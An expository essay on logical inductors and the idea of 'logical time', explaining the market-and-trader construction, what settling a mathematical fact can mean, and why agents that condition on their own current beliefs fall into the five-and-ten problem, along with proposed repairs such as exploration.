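# The Stages of a Logical Inductor as a Model of Logical Time

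## Logical inductors and counterfactuals about mathematical facts

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if a mathematical fact were different. Such claims come up whenever someone asks what a computer program would have brought about with another output, because the output of a deterministic program on a fixed input is a mathematical fact that can be calculated from the program's text and input. If a program in fact returns "left", the supposition that it returned "right" is provably false, and in classical logic anything follows from a provable falsehood. "If it had returned right, it would have earned a fortune" and "if it had returned right, it would have earned nothing" are then both true.

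Proposals from 2017 and 2018 use logical inductors to approach this puzzle. A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them in stages as proofs come in. The proposals treat these stages as moments of "logical time" and judge a counterfactual about a program's output by the probabilities from before that output became known. How well this works depends a good deal on how reliable the probabilities at any one stage are, and hence on how the inductor computes them.

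### Supposing what is provably false

Mathematicians often reason from false suppositions, mostly without trouble. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced logical inductors, uses Fermat's last theorem as an example. In 1993, a mathematician wondering what would follow if the theorem were false would have talked about elliptic curves that lack a property called modularity. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, the strictly logical answer has been that 1 = 2 and that the square root of 2 is a fraction. The answer about elliptic curves seems plainly better, but the rules of classical logic give no reason to prefer it.

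The matter is more pressing for decision theory, because comparing actions seems to require this kind of supposition. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. The agent will take one particular action, but to rank the alternatives it needs some account of what would happen if it took the others. The two standard methods for providing that account both run into difficulty.

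One method is to condition on the action, taking the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes it. But a sufficiently accurate description of the situation gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take, and probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined. The other method is to draw the situation as a graph of causes and effects, cut the arrows leading into the agent's action, set the action directly and read off the consequences.

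Soares and Fallenstein test the causal recipe on two identical programs that play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither program's action causes the other's, so the recipe changes one action while holding fixed the probability p that the other program cooperates. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so defecting is better for every p. Many decision theorists accept this conclusion, but the comparison relies on situations in which the same computation gives two different results. The causal graph has no arrow for the logical connection between the two outputs. Soares and Fallenstein judged that, as of 2014, no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals existed.

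### Uncertainty about arithmetic

Conditioning looks more promising if the false supposition can have a probability above zero. Standard probability theory rules this out for mathematical sentences because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Let B be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that B is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies B, since every sentence implies a truth of arithmetic, so B must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. A perfectly coherent reasoner is therefore certain of every digit of pi.

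Real reasoners do have such doubts, which are usually called logical uncertainty. Unlike with doubts about a coin toss, more thinking can remove them without any new observation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a case close to the opening puzzle, in which a program has to deal with an unfamiliar program and needs a degree of confidence about what the other program will do before any proof is available. A logical inductor supplies such degrees of confidence as numbers.

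### Prices, traders and the criterion

The first ingredient is a deductive process, a sequence of finite lists of sentences, D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. D_n represents what slow, careful deduction has established by stage n. Garrabrant and colleagues use "days" for what later writers call stages.

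The second ingredient is a market in which every sentence φ has a price P_n(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1, at each stage n. A share in φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so it is natural to read a price of 0.75 as a probability of 75%. Writers on the subject call these prices the inductor's beliefs, and they mean nothing more by "beliefs" than the prices.

Traders are programs that try to make money from the market. At stage n, a trader runs for at most polynomial time in n and produces orders to buy or sell shares. The size of an order can depend on all prices through stage n, as long as it varies continuously with them. A trader can place orders without any information about what a sentence means or whether it is true. For example, it can buy whichever of φ and "not not φ" is cheaper and sell the other.

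Scoring a trader requires valuing its shares before all the proofs are available. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with "worlds", assignments of true or false to every sentence. The worlds allowed at stage n are those that respect the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" and make everything in D_n true. A trader's holdings have a value in each such world. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all stages and the worlds allowed at each, are bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and so is a logical inductor over the deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

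A logical inductor cannot keep the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, because a trader could exploit it by buying one share per stage. Until the sentence appears in D_t, at some stage t, the trader has at most t/2 dollars at risk. From then on, every share is worth a dollar in every remaining world, so the trader gains 50 cents per stage without end.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately, and a trader spends five dollars on ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once "φ or ψ" enters the deductive process, the shares are together worth at least ten dollars in every remaining world. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader would exploit it.

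Classical arguments for the probability axioms rest on the requirement that no one can sell a reasoner a package of bets that is sure to lose. In mathematics, only a logically omniscient reasoner could meet this requirement. The logical induction criterion is weaker. It allows sure losses, provided that no efficient strategy with limited risk can keep winning without limit.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

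It is not obvious that any computable market meets this standard, because the traders respond to the same prices that are meant to withstand them. Consider a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own price at stage n is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly, buying below 50 cents and selling otherwise, no price would be stable. The continuity condition is there to ensure that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

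The algorithm in *Logical Induction* works through a list of all efficient traders. At stage n it takes the first n of them and makes a copy of each for every whole-dollar budget, scaled back so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget in any world not yet ruled out. It combines these copies into one trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b), and then looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, while keeping prices between 0 and 1, is continuous, so it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, so it cannot gain in any world. The algorithm finds a rational approximation by brute-force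 search, close enough that the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) at stage n.

The combined trader gains less than one dollar over all stages together. It contains a fixed fraction of every budgeted trader on the list, and the total losses of the others are bounded. If any single trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, so no single trader exploits it.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose only two traders deal in φ, neither is near its budget, and at price p the first orders 0.8 − p shares and the second 0.4 − p. Their weights, summed over budgets, are 1/2 and 1/4. The orders cancel when (0.8 − p)/2 + (0.4 − p)/4 = 0, so the price is about 0.67. If the two traders swap places on the list, the price drops to about 0.53. The order of the list is arbitrary, but it can affect prices at early stages.

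### Conditional prices and expectations

Conditional prices follow the textbook ratio:

P_n(B given A) = P_n(A and B) / P_n(A)

At a finite stage the prices may not yet respect the rules of probability, so the definition needs two additions. One is to cap the ratio at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that at stage 17 prices "A and B" at 0.12 and A at 0.01, because it has not yet learned how "and" works for these sentences. The ratio of these prices is 12, which the cap reduces to 1.

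The other addition concerns conditions with price zero, where the ratio does not exist. Here the paper sets the conditional price to 1, for every B. It does so mainly for convenience in stating theorems, though it mentions the principle that anything follows from a contradiction as a possible justification. The effect on counterfactuals is easy to see. Given a condition with price zero, "it would have earned a fortune" and "it would have earned nothing" both get conditional price 1, and the opening puzzle is back. (Conditional prices are otherwise well-behaved in the limit: they form a logical inductor for the theory with A added.)

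Decisions also need expected values. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that some formula defines, such as the payoff a program receives. For an ordinary random variable of this kind, the expectation equals the average, over all thresholds x from 0 to 1, of the probability that X exceeds x. The definition of E_n copies this with n evenly spaced thresholds:

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n−1)/n)]

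At stage 4, for instance, the thresholds are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If the four prices are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the expectation is 0.6. A payoff of 1 with probability 0.3, 1/2 with probability 0.6, and 0 otherwise has the same expectation. Replacing the prices with prices conditional on A gives the expectation of X given A.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the logical induction criterion alone, so these properties hold for every logical inductor, regardless of its algorithm. Five of them matter most for interpreting the stages.

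The price of each sentence converges. If it kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high at bounded risk. The limit is 1 for every theorem, 0 for every sentence the theory refutes, and strictly between 0 and 1 for every sentence it can neither prove nor refute.

A theorem's price can also be near 1 before the theorem is proved. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, one per stage, then the price of the n-th theorem at stage n approaches 1, however hard the theorems are to prove. The paper's example is a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n would settle the n-th case, but perhaps only at some astronomically late stage. The price of "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2" is still near 1 by stage n, once n is large enough. If the price were repeatedly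 well below 1, a trader could buy these underpriced sentences one at a time, waiting for each to pay out before buying the next.

Suppose a fraction p of the sentences in a quickly generated sequence are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different fraction of true sentences. Then the price of the n-th sentence at stage n approaches p. For sentences of the form "the k-th decimal digit of pi is a 7", with the digits far enough out, the price approaches 10%.

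The last two properties concern the inductor's prices for sentences about its own prices. A sentence like "the price of φ at stage n lies between 0.6 and 0.7" itself has a price at stage n. For any quickly generated sequence of such sentences, that price approaches 1 where the claim is clearly true and 0 where it is clearly false. The guarantee does not cover cases within a shrinking margin around the boundaries, and this exception avoids a paradox with sentences that amount to "my price at stage n is below 0.8". The price of these sentences converges to 0.8, staying so close that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below 0.8.

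A similar property, which the paper calls self-trust, holds for later prices. Roughly, the present price of φ, given that its price at a specified later stage will exceed p, is at least about p. For example, even if φ's present price is low, its conditional price given that the later price will exceed 0.95 is at least about 0.95. A companion theorem equates the present price with the present expectation of the later one, so prices have no predictable drift. Paradoxical sentences again need the blurred boundary, since a later price may be what makes such a sentence false.

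All of these guarantees hold in the limit. A price "approaches" a value if, for any margin of error, there is some stage after which the price stays within that margin. The theorems do not specify that stage, and no computable rule could give, for every sentence and margin, a stage after which the sentence's price is within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. With such a rule, one could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof and for a margin and a later stage than the rule gives for it, at which the price is still outside that margin. One of the two searches would have to succeed, because non-theorems have limiting prices below 1. But no method can decide theoremhood for a theory strong enough to describe computer programs.

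If we change a logical inductor's prices at finitely many stages in any way, for example by setting every price at stage 23 to zero, it is also still a logical inductor. The criterion therefore does not constrain the prices at any single stage considered by itself, which is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on a particular stage.

### One binary digit, stage by stage

The sentence "the N-th binary digit of pi is 1" shows what a typical history might look like, provided N is large compared with the stage. A polynomial-time trader can compute the n-th digit at stage n, so it can predict the digits if they are taken in order. Garrabrant and colleagues instead pick positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. They assume, as most people would, that the digits there cannot be predicted efficiently. For binary digits, the pseudorandomness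 theorem then gives a price near 0.5.

The figures below are made up for illustration. In this example, the digit is actually 1, computing it takes about 10^12 steps, and the quickest trader to attempt it has n² steps at stage n, which is enough from stage 1,000,000 on.

| Stage n | Situation | P_n("the N-th binary digit is 1") |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No trader has placed an order on the sentence | 0 |
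| 1,000 | Traders deal in digits of pi generally; none can compute this one | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | The same, with a longer record behind the prices | 0.50 |
| 2,000,000 | Some traders can compute the digit and buy | 0.96 |
| Beyond 10^12 | A full proof has entered D_n | 0.999 |

The price in the first row is zero because the algorithm gives a non-zero price only to sentences that the combined trader trades. The sentence "the N-th binary digit is 0" would also have price zero at that stage. The rise in the fourth row is plausible but not guaranteed. A trader that is right about one digit earns only a bounded sum before the price rises, so the criterion requires the price to rise eventually, but not by any particular time.

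Suppose a program Q prints the N-th binary digit of pi, and we want to know what Q would have printed if the digit had been 0. At stage 100,000, "the digit is 0" might have a price of 0.50, and "the digit is 0 and Q prints 0" a price of 0.49. The conditional price of "Q prints 0" is the ratio of the two, 0.98, which is the answer we want. After the digit is proved to be 1, the price of "the digit is 0" is perhaps 0.001. The conjunction might then have a price of 0.0001 or 0.0009, since both are close enough to its limit of zero, and the ratio would be 0.1 or 0.9. If the price of "the digit is 0" is exactly zero, every sentence has a conditional price of 1.

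Garrabrant and colleagues see the same contrast in the case of Fermat's last theorem. Until the deductive process rules out the worlds in which the theorem fails, the prices have to allow for its failure, and if the proof takes a long time, those prices are likely to be reasonable. But they have not proved this. The limiting price of the theorem's falsity is 0, and the guarantees for conditional prices do not cover such a condition. The paper lists counterfactuals of this kind among its open problems.

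## Stages as moments of logical time

In the pi example, the useful answer came from prices held before the digit was known. "Before" here refers to an informal ordering of mathematical facts that the proposals rely on, which their proponents call logical time. One computation comes after another in this ordering if it depends on the other's result. Calendar dates don't determine the order, since the digit never changes and a stage of a logical inductor is a step in a calculation that someone could run on any date.

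### Dependence as an order

The standard illustration is a chess example from Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018). A player considers moving a bishop, imagines a game that might follow, sees that it ends in a loss several moves later, and leaves the bishop where it is. Nobody plays the losing game on a board, but it is a definite sequence of moves, and the player's real choice depends on how it ends. The real game is therefore logically later than the imagined one. In clock time the order would be reversed, since the imagined game runs several moves past the present position.

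The two kinds of time also differ in Parfit's Hitchhiker, a decision problem in which a traveller stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver on reaching town. The driver is an expert at reading faces and offers a lift only if the promise looks sincere. The driver judges the traveller hours before any payment, using experience with other people whose reasoning resembles the traveller's. According to abramdemski, the prediction is possible because of a fact about how facial expressions go with behaviour, and this fact lies much earlier in logical time.

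Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, had already sketched the idea as a network of nodes joined by arrows of influence, with the reasoner as one node. A fact is in the reasoner's past if a path of arrows leads from the fact to the reasoner, and the reasoner can observe it. A fact is in the reasoner's future if a path leads from the reasoner to the fact, and the reasoner controls it. If no path runs either way, the fact is separate, and evaluating it before or after the reasoner changes neither result. For the chess player, the imagined game is in the past, the result of the real game is in the future, and a remote digit of pi is separate.

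Someone can have control in this sense without wanting it. For example, someone who considers the sentence "you assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence" controls whether it is true, and might prefer not to. Garrabrant used this picture to suggest why logical inductors do not seem entirely Bayesian. The usual arguments for Bayesian probability assume that the facts stay the same whatever one believes. That assumption fails for facts in the reasoner's future, and a logical inductor has to assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities.

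### Time of proof

To illustrate the ordering, abramdemski offers a toy model in which a theorem prover proves every theorem in some order, for example from the shortest proof to the longest. The logical time of a fact is its place in that order. Although mathematical truth is timeless, any procedure for proving theorems has to prove some before others.

This might help with counterfactuals because a reasoner limited to short proofs can suppose that a provable sentence φ is false without deriving a contradiction. Suppose the shortest proof of φ has a million characters. A thousand-character derivation of a contradiction from "not φ" would give a proof of φ not much longer than that, and no such proof exists. The reasoner can derive a contradiction only once it can use proofs about as long as the shortest proof of φ.

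Comparing reasoners by proof length is harder when they use different axioms, because stronger axioms can shorten proofs enormously. Consider the claim that Peano arithmetic contains no proof of a contradiction with fewer than 10^100 characters. Peano arithmetic can prove this, but the proof is extremely long. With "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as an extra axiom, the proof takes a few lines. Logical time in the toy model therefore has two dimensions: the length of the proofs a reasoner can reach and the strength of its axioms.

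One reasoner can be ahead of another in proof length but behind in axiom strength. In abramdemski's example, an agent with weak axioms can consult arbitrarily long proofs, while a predictor with strong axioms uses only short ones. The agent judges that the predictor is earlier in logical time because its proofs are short, and concludes that nothing the agent does can affect the prediction. An outside observer can see that the predictor's stronger axioms let it work out what the agent will do, and that agents who act as if they controlled the prediction could do better.

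Logical induction is supposed to merge the two dimensions. The argument is that a logical inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger axioms would predict, so more computation has roughly the same effect as stronger axioms. Two results support this, at least for the outputs of programs that halt.

The first is a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues about consistency. It applies to any consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, even one much stronger than the theory behind the deductive process, and to any computable function f, however fast it grows. The stage-n price of "this theory has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) characters" approaches 1 as n grows. With f(n) = 10^n, the claim for stage 100 is about proofs of at most 10^100 characters, though its price may become high only later.

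The second is an elementary fact about halting programs. Peano arithmetic can prove what such a program returns, at worst by writing out the whole run. A stronger theory that includes Peano arithmetic would therefore be inconsistent if it proved a different output. So a reasoner who trusts that the stronger theory is consistent, up to the proof lengths involved, can also trust its short proofs about outputs. The stronger axioms save time, and a late enough stage can save much of the same time.

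The merger is incomplete because Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute the unrestricted claim that it is consistent. The limiting price of that claim therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a predictor that takes the claim as an axiom is certain of something that no stage ever settles. As abramdemski points out, both ways of getting ahead are also risky, because early prices can be wrong and stronger axioms can turn out to be inconsistent.

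### Three readings of "settled"

In the one-dimensional case, each stage of a given logical inductor is a moment of logical time, and the facts settled by stage k are the past of moment k. The difficulty is that "settled" can mean at least three things.

On the proof reading, a fact is settled at stage k if it appears in D_k. If D_k contains the theorems with proofs of at most k characters, this is the toy model. A slightly broader version also counts facts that follow from D_k by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, if D_k contains "φ or ψ" and "not ψ", then φ is settled even if it is not in D_k. Garrabrant and colleagues use this broader version in one of their proofs and call the remaining sentences open. Checking whether a sentence is open can be slow, so at stage n the trader in their proof uses a faster check that stops after n steps. A sentence may have been settled for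 some time before this check detects it.

On the computation reading, a fact is settled at stage k if some trader active at that stage has time to compute it. (In the standard algorithm, the k-th trader on the list starts trading at stage k.) The trader has to carry out a calculation that determines the answer, because a trader that simply buys every sentence is also right about every truth. Facts need not settle in numerical order on this reading. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* considers an inductor that bets on the bits of one infinite sequence. By stage n, its prices tend to be decent for an initial run of bits whose length is polynomial in n. They also tend to be decent for bits in easily computed patterns, such as bits 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so bit 10,000 can settle before bit 9,999.

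On the price reading, a fact is settled at stage k if its price is within some margin of 0 or 1, say 0.05, at stage k and at every later stage. The condition on later stages matters because a price can be close to 1 at one stage and fall at the next. Because of this condition, it may be impossible to tell from the prices up to stage k whether a sentence priced at 0.97 is settled.

These readings can differ enormously. Suppose a slow program S always returns an even number, although no general proof of this exists, and takes 10^(n−1) steps on input n. Let φ_n be the sentence "S returns an even number on input n". As with the earlier program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the price of φ_n at stage n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, for large n, the price of φ_n is near 1 at stage n and at every later stage.

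The table compares φ_50 with the binary digit of pi from the earlier example. The figures, again invented, assume that the quickest trader to attempt either calculation has n² steps at stage n, and that the inductor has learned the pattern in S by stage 50.

| Reading of "settled" | φ_50 settles at about stage | The digit of pi settles at about stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 10^49 | 10^12 |
| Computation | 3 × 10^24 | 1,000,000 |
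| Price | 50 | 2,000,000 |

The digit comes first on the proof and computation readings, while φ_50 comes first on the price reading. So whether one fact lies in another's logical past can depend on the reading.

A universal inductor is a logical inductor that is shown no theorems and learns about a theory only by being conditioned on it. Its D_k never contains any arithmetic, so the proof reading gives it no past at all. Yet according to *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors*, a powerful universal inductor already has the digits of pi in its probabilities. A short program can print the digits of pi forever, but describing a string that matches pi for a very long time and then departs from it takes a longer program. The inductor favours simpler strings, so it has good beliefs about late digits in any string that starts out like pi.

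The price reading matters most for counterfactuals, because conditional prices are ratios of prices. If the price of "S returned an odd number on input 50" is already near zero, it helps little that the proof is still 10^49 stages away.

### Where stages and dependence differ

Stages form a single line, so of any two, one comes first. Dependence is only a partial order, since two facts may have no influence on each other. For example, neither the digit of pi nor the output of S depends on the other, but the table puts one before the other on every reading. The disagreement between the readings is not about anything in the two computations.

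By itself, the extra ordering may do little harm. In a counterfactual where S returns a different number, the digit of pi should stay the same. At an early stage the inductor has not settled the digit, but its price should be about 0.5 whatever one supposes about S, so conditioning on a different output barely changes that price. Problems arise if the prices link two facts that merely happen to be correlated.

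A fact can also settle before the facts it depends on. Let R be a program that runs S on input 50 and prints "even" or "odd". R depends on the output of S, so it is later in logical time. But on the price reading, "R prints 'even'" can settle at about the same stage as φ_50, while the exact number that S returns may remain unsettled until a trader can finish the run, some 10^24 stages later. The prices are still consistent, because "S returned 7" also has a price near zero by then. But the inductor no longer has useful prices for what R would have printed if S had returned 7, even though the exact output of S is still unsettled.

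The opposite mismatch is more common. By the time the chess player moves, an inductor could have settled thousands of digits of pi and the factors of many large numbers. The proposed correspondence places all of these in that stage's past. In Garrabrant's picture they are separate, because they affect neither the player's reasoning nor anything the player observes.

The stages also have no unique order. A deductive process can be any computable, growing sequence of finite lists. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. The order would then follow the mathematicians' interests. One could also put any theorem into D_1 without changing which theorems eventually appear. On the proof reading, that theorem would then belong to the past of every moment.

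When a digit settles also depends on the list of traders. If the only trader able to compute the digit of pi in good time were number 5,000,000 on the list, the digit would settle at stage 5,000,000 on the computation reading, rather than at stage 1,000,000. Prices at finitely many stages can be anything, so no order of settling over a bounded range of stages holds for every logical inductor. In a comment on the chess post, a reader called dranorter asks when, and how far, different agents would have reason to use compatible notions of logical time.

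Some comparisons hold for every logical inductor over the same theory, provided they concern whole sequences. The price of φ_n at stage n approaches 1 in all of them. For the n-th of the Ackermann-position binary digits of pi, assumed unpredictable as before, it approaches 0.5. So for all large enough n, φ_n is settled by stage n and the corresponding digit is not. Inductors differ only in how large n has to be. This is a real ordering by difficulty of prediction, but we can't tell from it which computation uses which.

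### What a stage can stand for

The person who did most to introduce logical time, abramdemski, calls it an informal concept and an aid to intuition, and warns readers "don't take it too seriously". abramdemski also discourages attempts to define it formally, except as part of formal work on logical causality, on the grounds that a picture of logical time is just a picture of logical causality, or of logical counterfactuals, and "adds nothing, formally".

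A serious objection to using logical time to explain logical counterfactuals is that the explanation seems circular. To know whether one computation comes after another, one has to know whether it depends on the other's result. Dependence seems to be a matter of what would have changed if that result had been different, which is the kind of question a theory of logical counterfactuals is meant to answer.

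The stages of an inductor avoid this circularity because their definition does not mention dependence. In principle, anyone can run the algorithm to stage k and read off the prices. However, the order of stages may not match logical time, as the cases above show, so it is better to treat the stages as a model of logical time that can be right or wrong than as a definition of it.

A claim within the model must specify the inductor, its deductive process, the stage and the reading of "settled", and can then be quite definite. In the earlier example, the price of "the digit is 0" at stage 100,000 was 0.50, and no trader active at that stage had time to compute the digit. The conditional prices at that stage therefore describe the inductor's expectations if the digit is 0, undistorted by knowledge of the real digit. This claim concerns information and does not establish that the events the prices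 link to the digit depend on it.

The stages divide facts only into settled and unsettled, whereas Garrabrant also divides unsettled facts into those in the reasoner's future and those that are separate. A remote digit of pi and the agent's own next action can both have a price of 0.5 at stage k, although the agent controls only the action. Anyone who uses the prices to choose an action must therefore also specify which facts the agent controls, because the prices alone do not distinguish them.

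## Why conditioning on present beliefs fails

An agent that bases its decisions on a logical inductor could treat its own output as the fact to suppose. At stage n it would use the prices P_n to work out its expected payoff conditional on each available action, and then take the action with the highest figure. If this rule worked, there would be no need to go back to an earlier stage. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that it can fail in about the simplest decision problem there is. (The second obstacle, a separate one, concerns an agent that knows a bit its predictor does not.)

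### The five-and-ten agent

The agent chooses between 5 and 10, and its payoff is a tenth of the number it chooses. There is one such agent for each stage, and each consults the prices at its own stage:

U_n = A_n / 10

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n given A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n given A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise

Garrabrant describes a logical inductor for which A_n converges to 5, even though taking 5 yields only 0.5 and taking 10 yields 1.

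The construction follows the usual algorithm, except that one trader starts with most of the money in the market. This trader keeps the expected payoff from taking 5 near 0.5, which is correct, and the expected payoff from taking 10 near 0, which is badly wrong. The agent therefore takes 5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about 5 were accurate and its bets about 10 applied only if the agent took 10. It can do the same at the next stage. Other traders may bet that 10 pays 1, but they have too little money to move the expectation much, and they never gain any from being right because their bets are void too.

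Traders in this market can only buy and sell shares in sentences, so they have to construct conditional bets from those shares. In the method Garrabrant and colleagues give, a trader bets on B given A by buying one share of "A and B" and selling P_n(B given A) shares of A. The sale brings in as much money as the purchase costs. If A is false, both kinds of share are worthless, so the trader neither gains nor loses.

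Suppose that "A_n = 10" has a price of 0.02 and "A_n = 10 and U_n > 1/2" has a price of 0.001, so the conditional price is 0.05. The wealthy trader reverses the recipe to bet against a high payoff. It sells one share of the conjunction for a tenth of a cent and buys 0.05 shares of "A_n = 10" for the same amount. If the agent took 10, the trader would owe a dollar and collect 5 cents, losing 95 cents. But the agent takes 5, so the trader owes nothing.

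The inductor's mistake can persist even though it is easy to prove that taking 10 pays 1. "A_n = 10 and U_n ≤ 1/2" is refutable for every n, so its price at stage n has to approach zero. But the price of "A_n = 10" also approaches zero, because the agent never takes 10. The two prices in the example could fall to 0.0002 and 0.00001, and the conditional price would still be 0.05. The inductor can therefore assign almost no probability to the agent taking 10 and receiving a low payoff, while its expected payoff given 10 stays near 0.

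The construction assumes that the deductive process works out A_n and U_n by stage n + 1. Until then the trader could still lose its 95 cents, so the bet ties up part of its fortune. If this takes longer, the trader can bet at more widely spaced stages, and the agent goes wrong at those stages.

Garrabrant proves only that such an inductor exists, and other inductors may lead the agent to take 10. In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat explains that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often use something like worst-case analysis, which assumes an adversarial trader with enough money. Eisenstat expects problems found this way to correspond to real ones, but calls the question difficult.

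### Closure under conditioning

Prices conditional on a fixed sentence ψ form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added. This theorem seems to rule out the failure, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove it with the same conditional bets. If a trader could exploit the conditional market, a second trader could copy it in the original market by betting on φ given ψ wherever the first buys φ. The copy would do about as well as the first trader in worlds where ψ is true, and its bets would neither gain nor lose if ψ is false. It would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible for a logical inductor.

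This argument relies on the price of ψ staying above some positive number at all but finitely many stages, which it does if ψ is consistent with the theory. If the agent at stage 100 takes 5, "A_100 = 10" is inconsistent with the theory. Once the deductive process rules the sentence out, no worlds remain in which to value a trader's holdings in the conditional market. Exploitation requires values with no upper bound, and the finitely many earlier stages supply only finitely many values. So no trader exploits the conditional market, whatever its prices are. An expected payoff of 0, 0.37 or 1 given "A_100 = 10" meets the criterion. The theorem still holds, but it does not constrain the prices, even at stages long before the refutation.

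The agent's condition also changes at each stage, from "A_1 = 10" to "A_2 = 10" and so on. The theorem's second part covers changing conditions, but only when they accumulate, so that the prices at stage n are conditional on the first n sentences together. The agent conditions only on the latest sentence. Even if it conditioned on all of them, they would be inconsistent with the theory if A_n were 5 at even one stage.

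### Two repairs

Eisenstat also points out that this particular case can be repaired simply, by requiring the inductor's prices at each stage to satisfy the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and to equal 1 for everything already proved. The comment does not spell out the steps, but they are easy to supply. "If A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" has a short proof, so for large n it is in D_n. The price of "A_n = 10 and U_n is less than 1" is then zero, and the expected payoff given 10 is exactly 1, however small the price of "A_n = 10" and however rich the trader. If the price of "A_n = 10" is zero, the convention for such conditions also gives an expected payoff of 1. The expected payoff given 5 can't be higher, and ties go to 10, so the agent takes 10.

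Another commenter, cousin_it, had noted that agents with unlimited power to search for proofs don't have this problem, which suggests that it comes from approximating such agents. Eisenstat replied that logical inductors are wanted for cases where the agent lacks the computing power to prove each action's payoff and must generalise from experience. The five-and-ten problem only illustrates the difficulty. In the cases that matter, D_n does not contain the link between action and payoff, so the repair can't use it.

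Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a scheme, presented as partly the work of others, that avoids conditional prices. Each trader receives a possible action as input along with the stage number. The algorithm runs a separate market for each action, using the orders that the traders place when given that action. For each action a, this produces probabilities P_n[a] over n-bit strings that describe the world. The agent averages its payoff over those strings and takes the action with the highest average.

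To score the traders, the algorithm recomputes the earlier stages, finds the action the agent took at each, and counts only the orders the traders placed when given those actions. The sequence of markets for the actions taken is a universal inductor with respect to efficient traders who know those actions.

This removes the division by a tiny price, but nothing checks the markets for actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose a rich trader predicts a payoff of 0.5 if the agent takes 5 and 0 if it takes 10. The agent takes 5, so the algorithm scores only the first prediction and the trader has a perfect record. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a natural baseline and thinks it probably suffers from "spurious counterfactuals". The term comes from work on agents that act on proofs, where an agent might prove that taking 10 would pay nothing and therefore take 5. What it proved is then true, but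 only because the agent does not take 10.

### Exploration

In both the original market and Benson-Tilsen's, bad predictions about 10 persist because no one ever loses money on them. William_S, a reader of Garrabrant's post, asked whether adding traders who keep the price of every action above some minimum would be enough. Eisenstat replied that it would not, because a trader loses nothing on a void bet, however likely its condition seemed beforehand. The pessimistic trader loses money only if the agent occasionally takes 10.

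Garrabrant therefore considers an agent that explores. It has a small threshold ε and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take 5.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take 10.
3. If the expected payoff given 5 is higher than the expected payoff given 10, take 5.
4. Otherwise, take 10.

The agent needs no source of random numbers. Suppose rule 3 favours 5. Then the agent takes 10 exactly when the price of "A_n = 10" is below ε, so the sentence is equivalent to the claim that its own price is below ε. As with the similar sentence about 0.8, no efficient trader can predict whether the price will be above or below the threshold. The agent then takes 10 at about a fraction ε of the stages.

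The wealthy trader now loses money. If ε is 0.01 and the trader loses a dollar each time the agent takes 10, a fortune of 1,000 dollars lasts about 100,000 stages. The traders on the other side of these bets collect what it loses, and the expected payoff given 10 rises towards 1. Garrabrant reports that the agent converges to taking 10 except for a proportion ε of the time. (More precisely, the running fraction of stages at which it takes 5 has a lower limit of at most ε.)

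This repair requires the agent to keep taking actions that it believes to be bad. Occasionally taking the 5 is harmless, but *Musings on Exploration* gives dangerous examples, such as flying downward when close to the ground and launching a nuclear arsenal. In a world with irreversible mistakes, an agent that never stops exploring will eventually make one. The five-and-ten problem doesn't show this danger, because each stage is scored separately and no choice can make the later ones worse.

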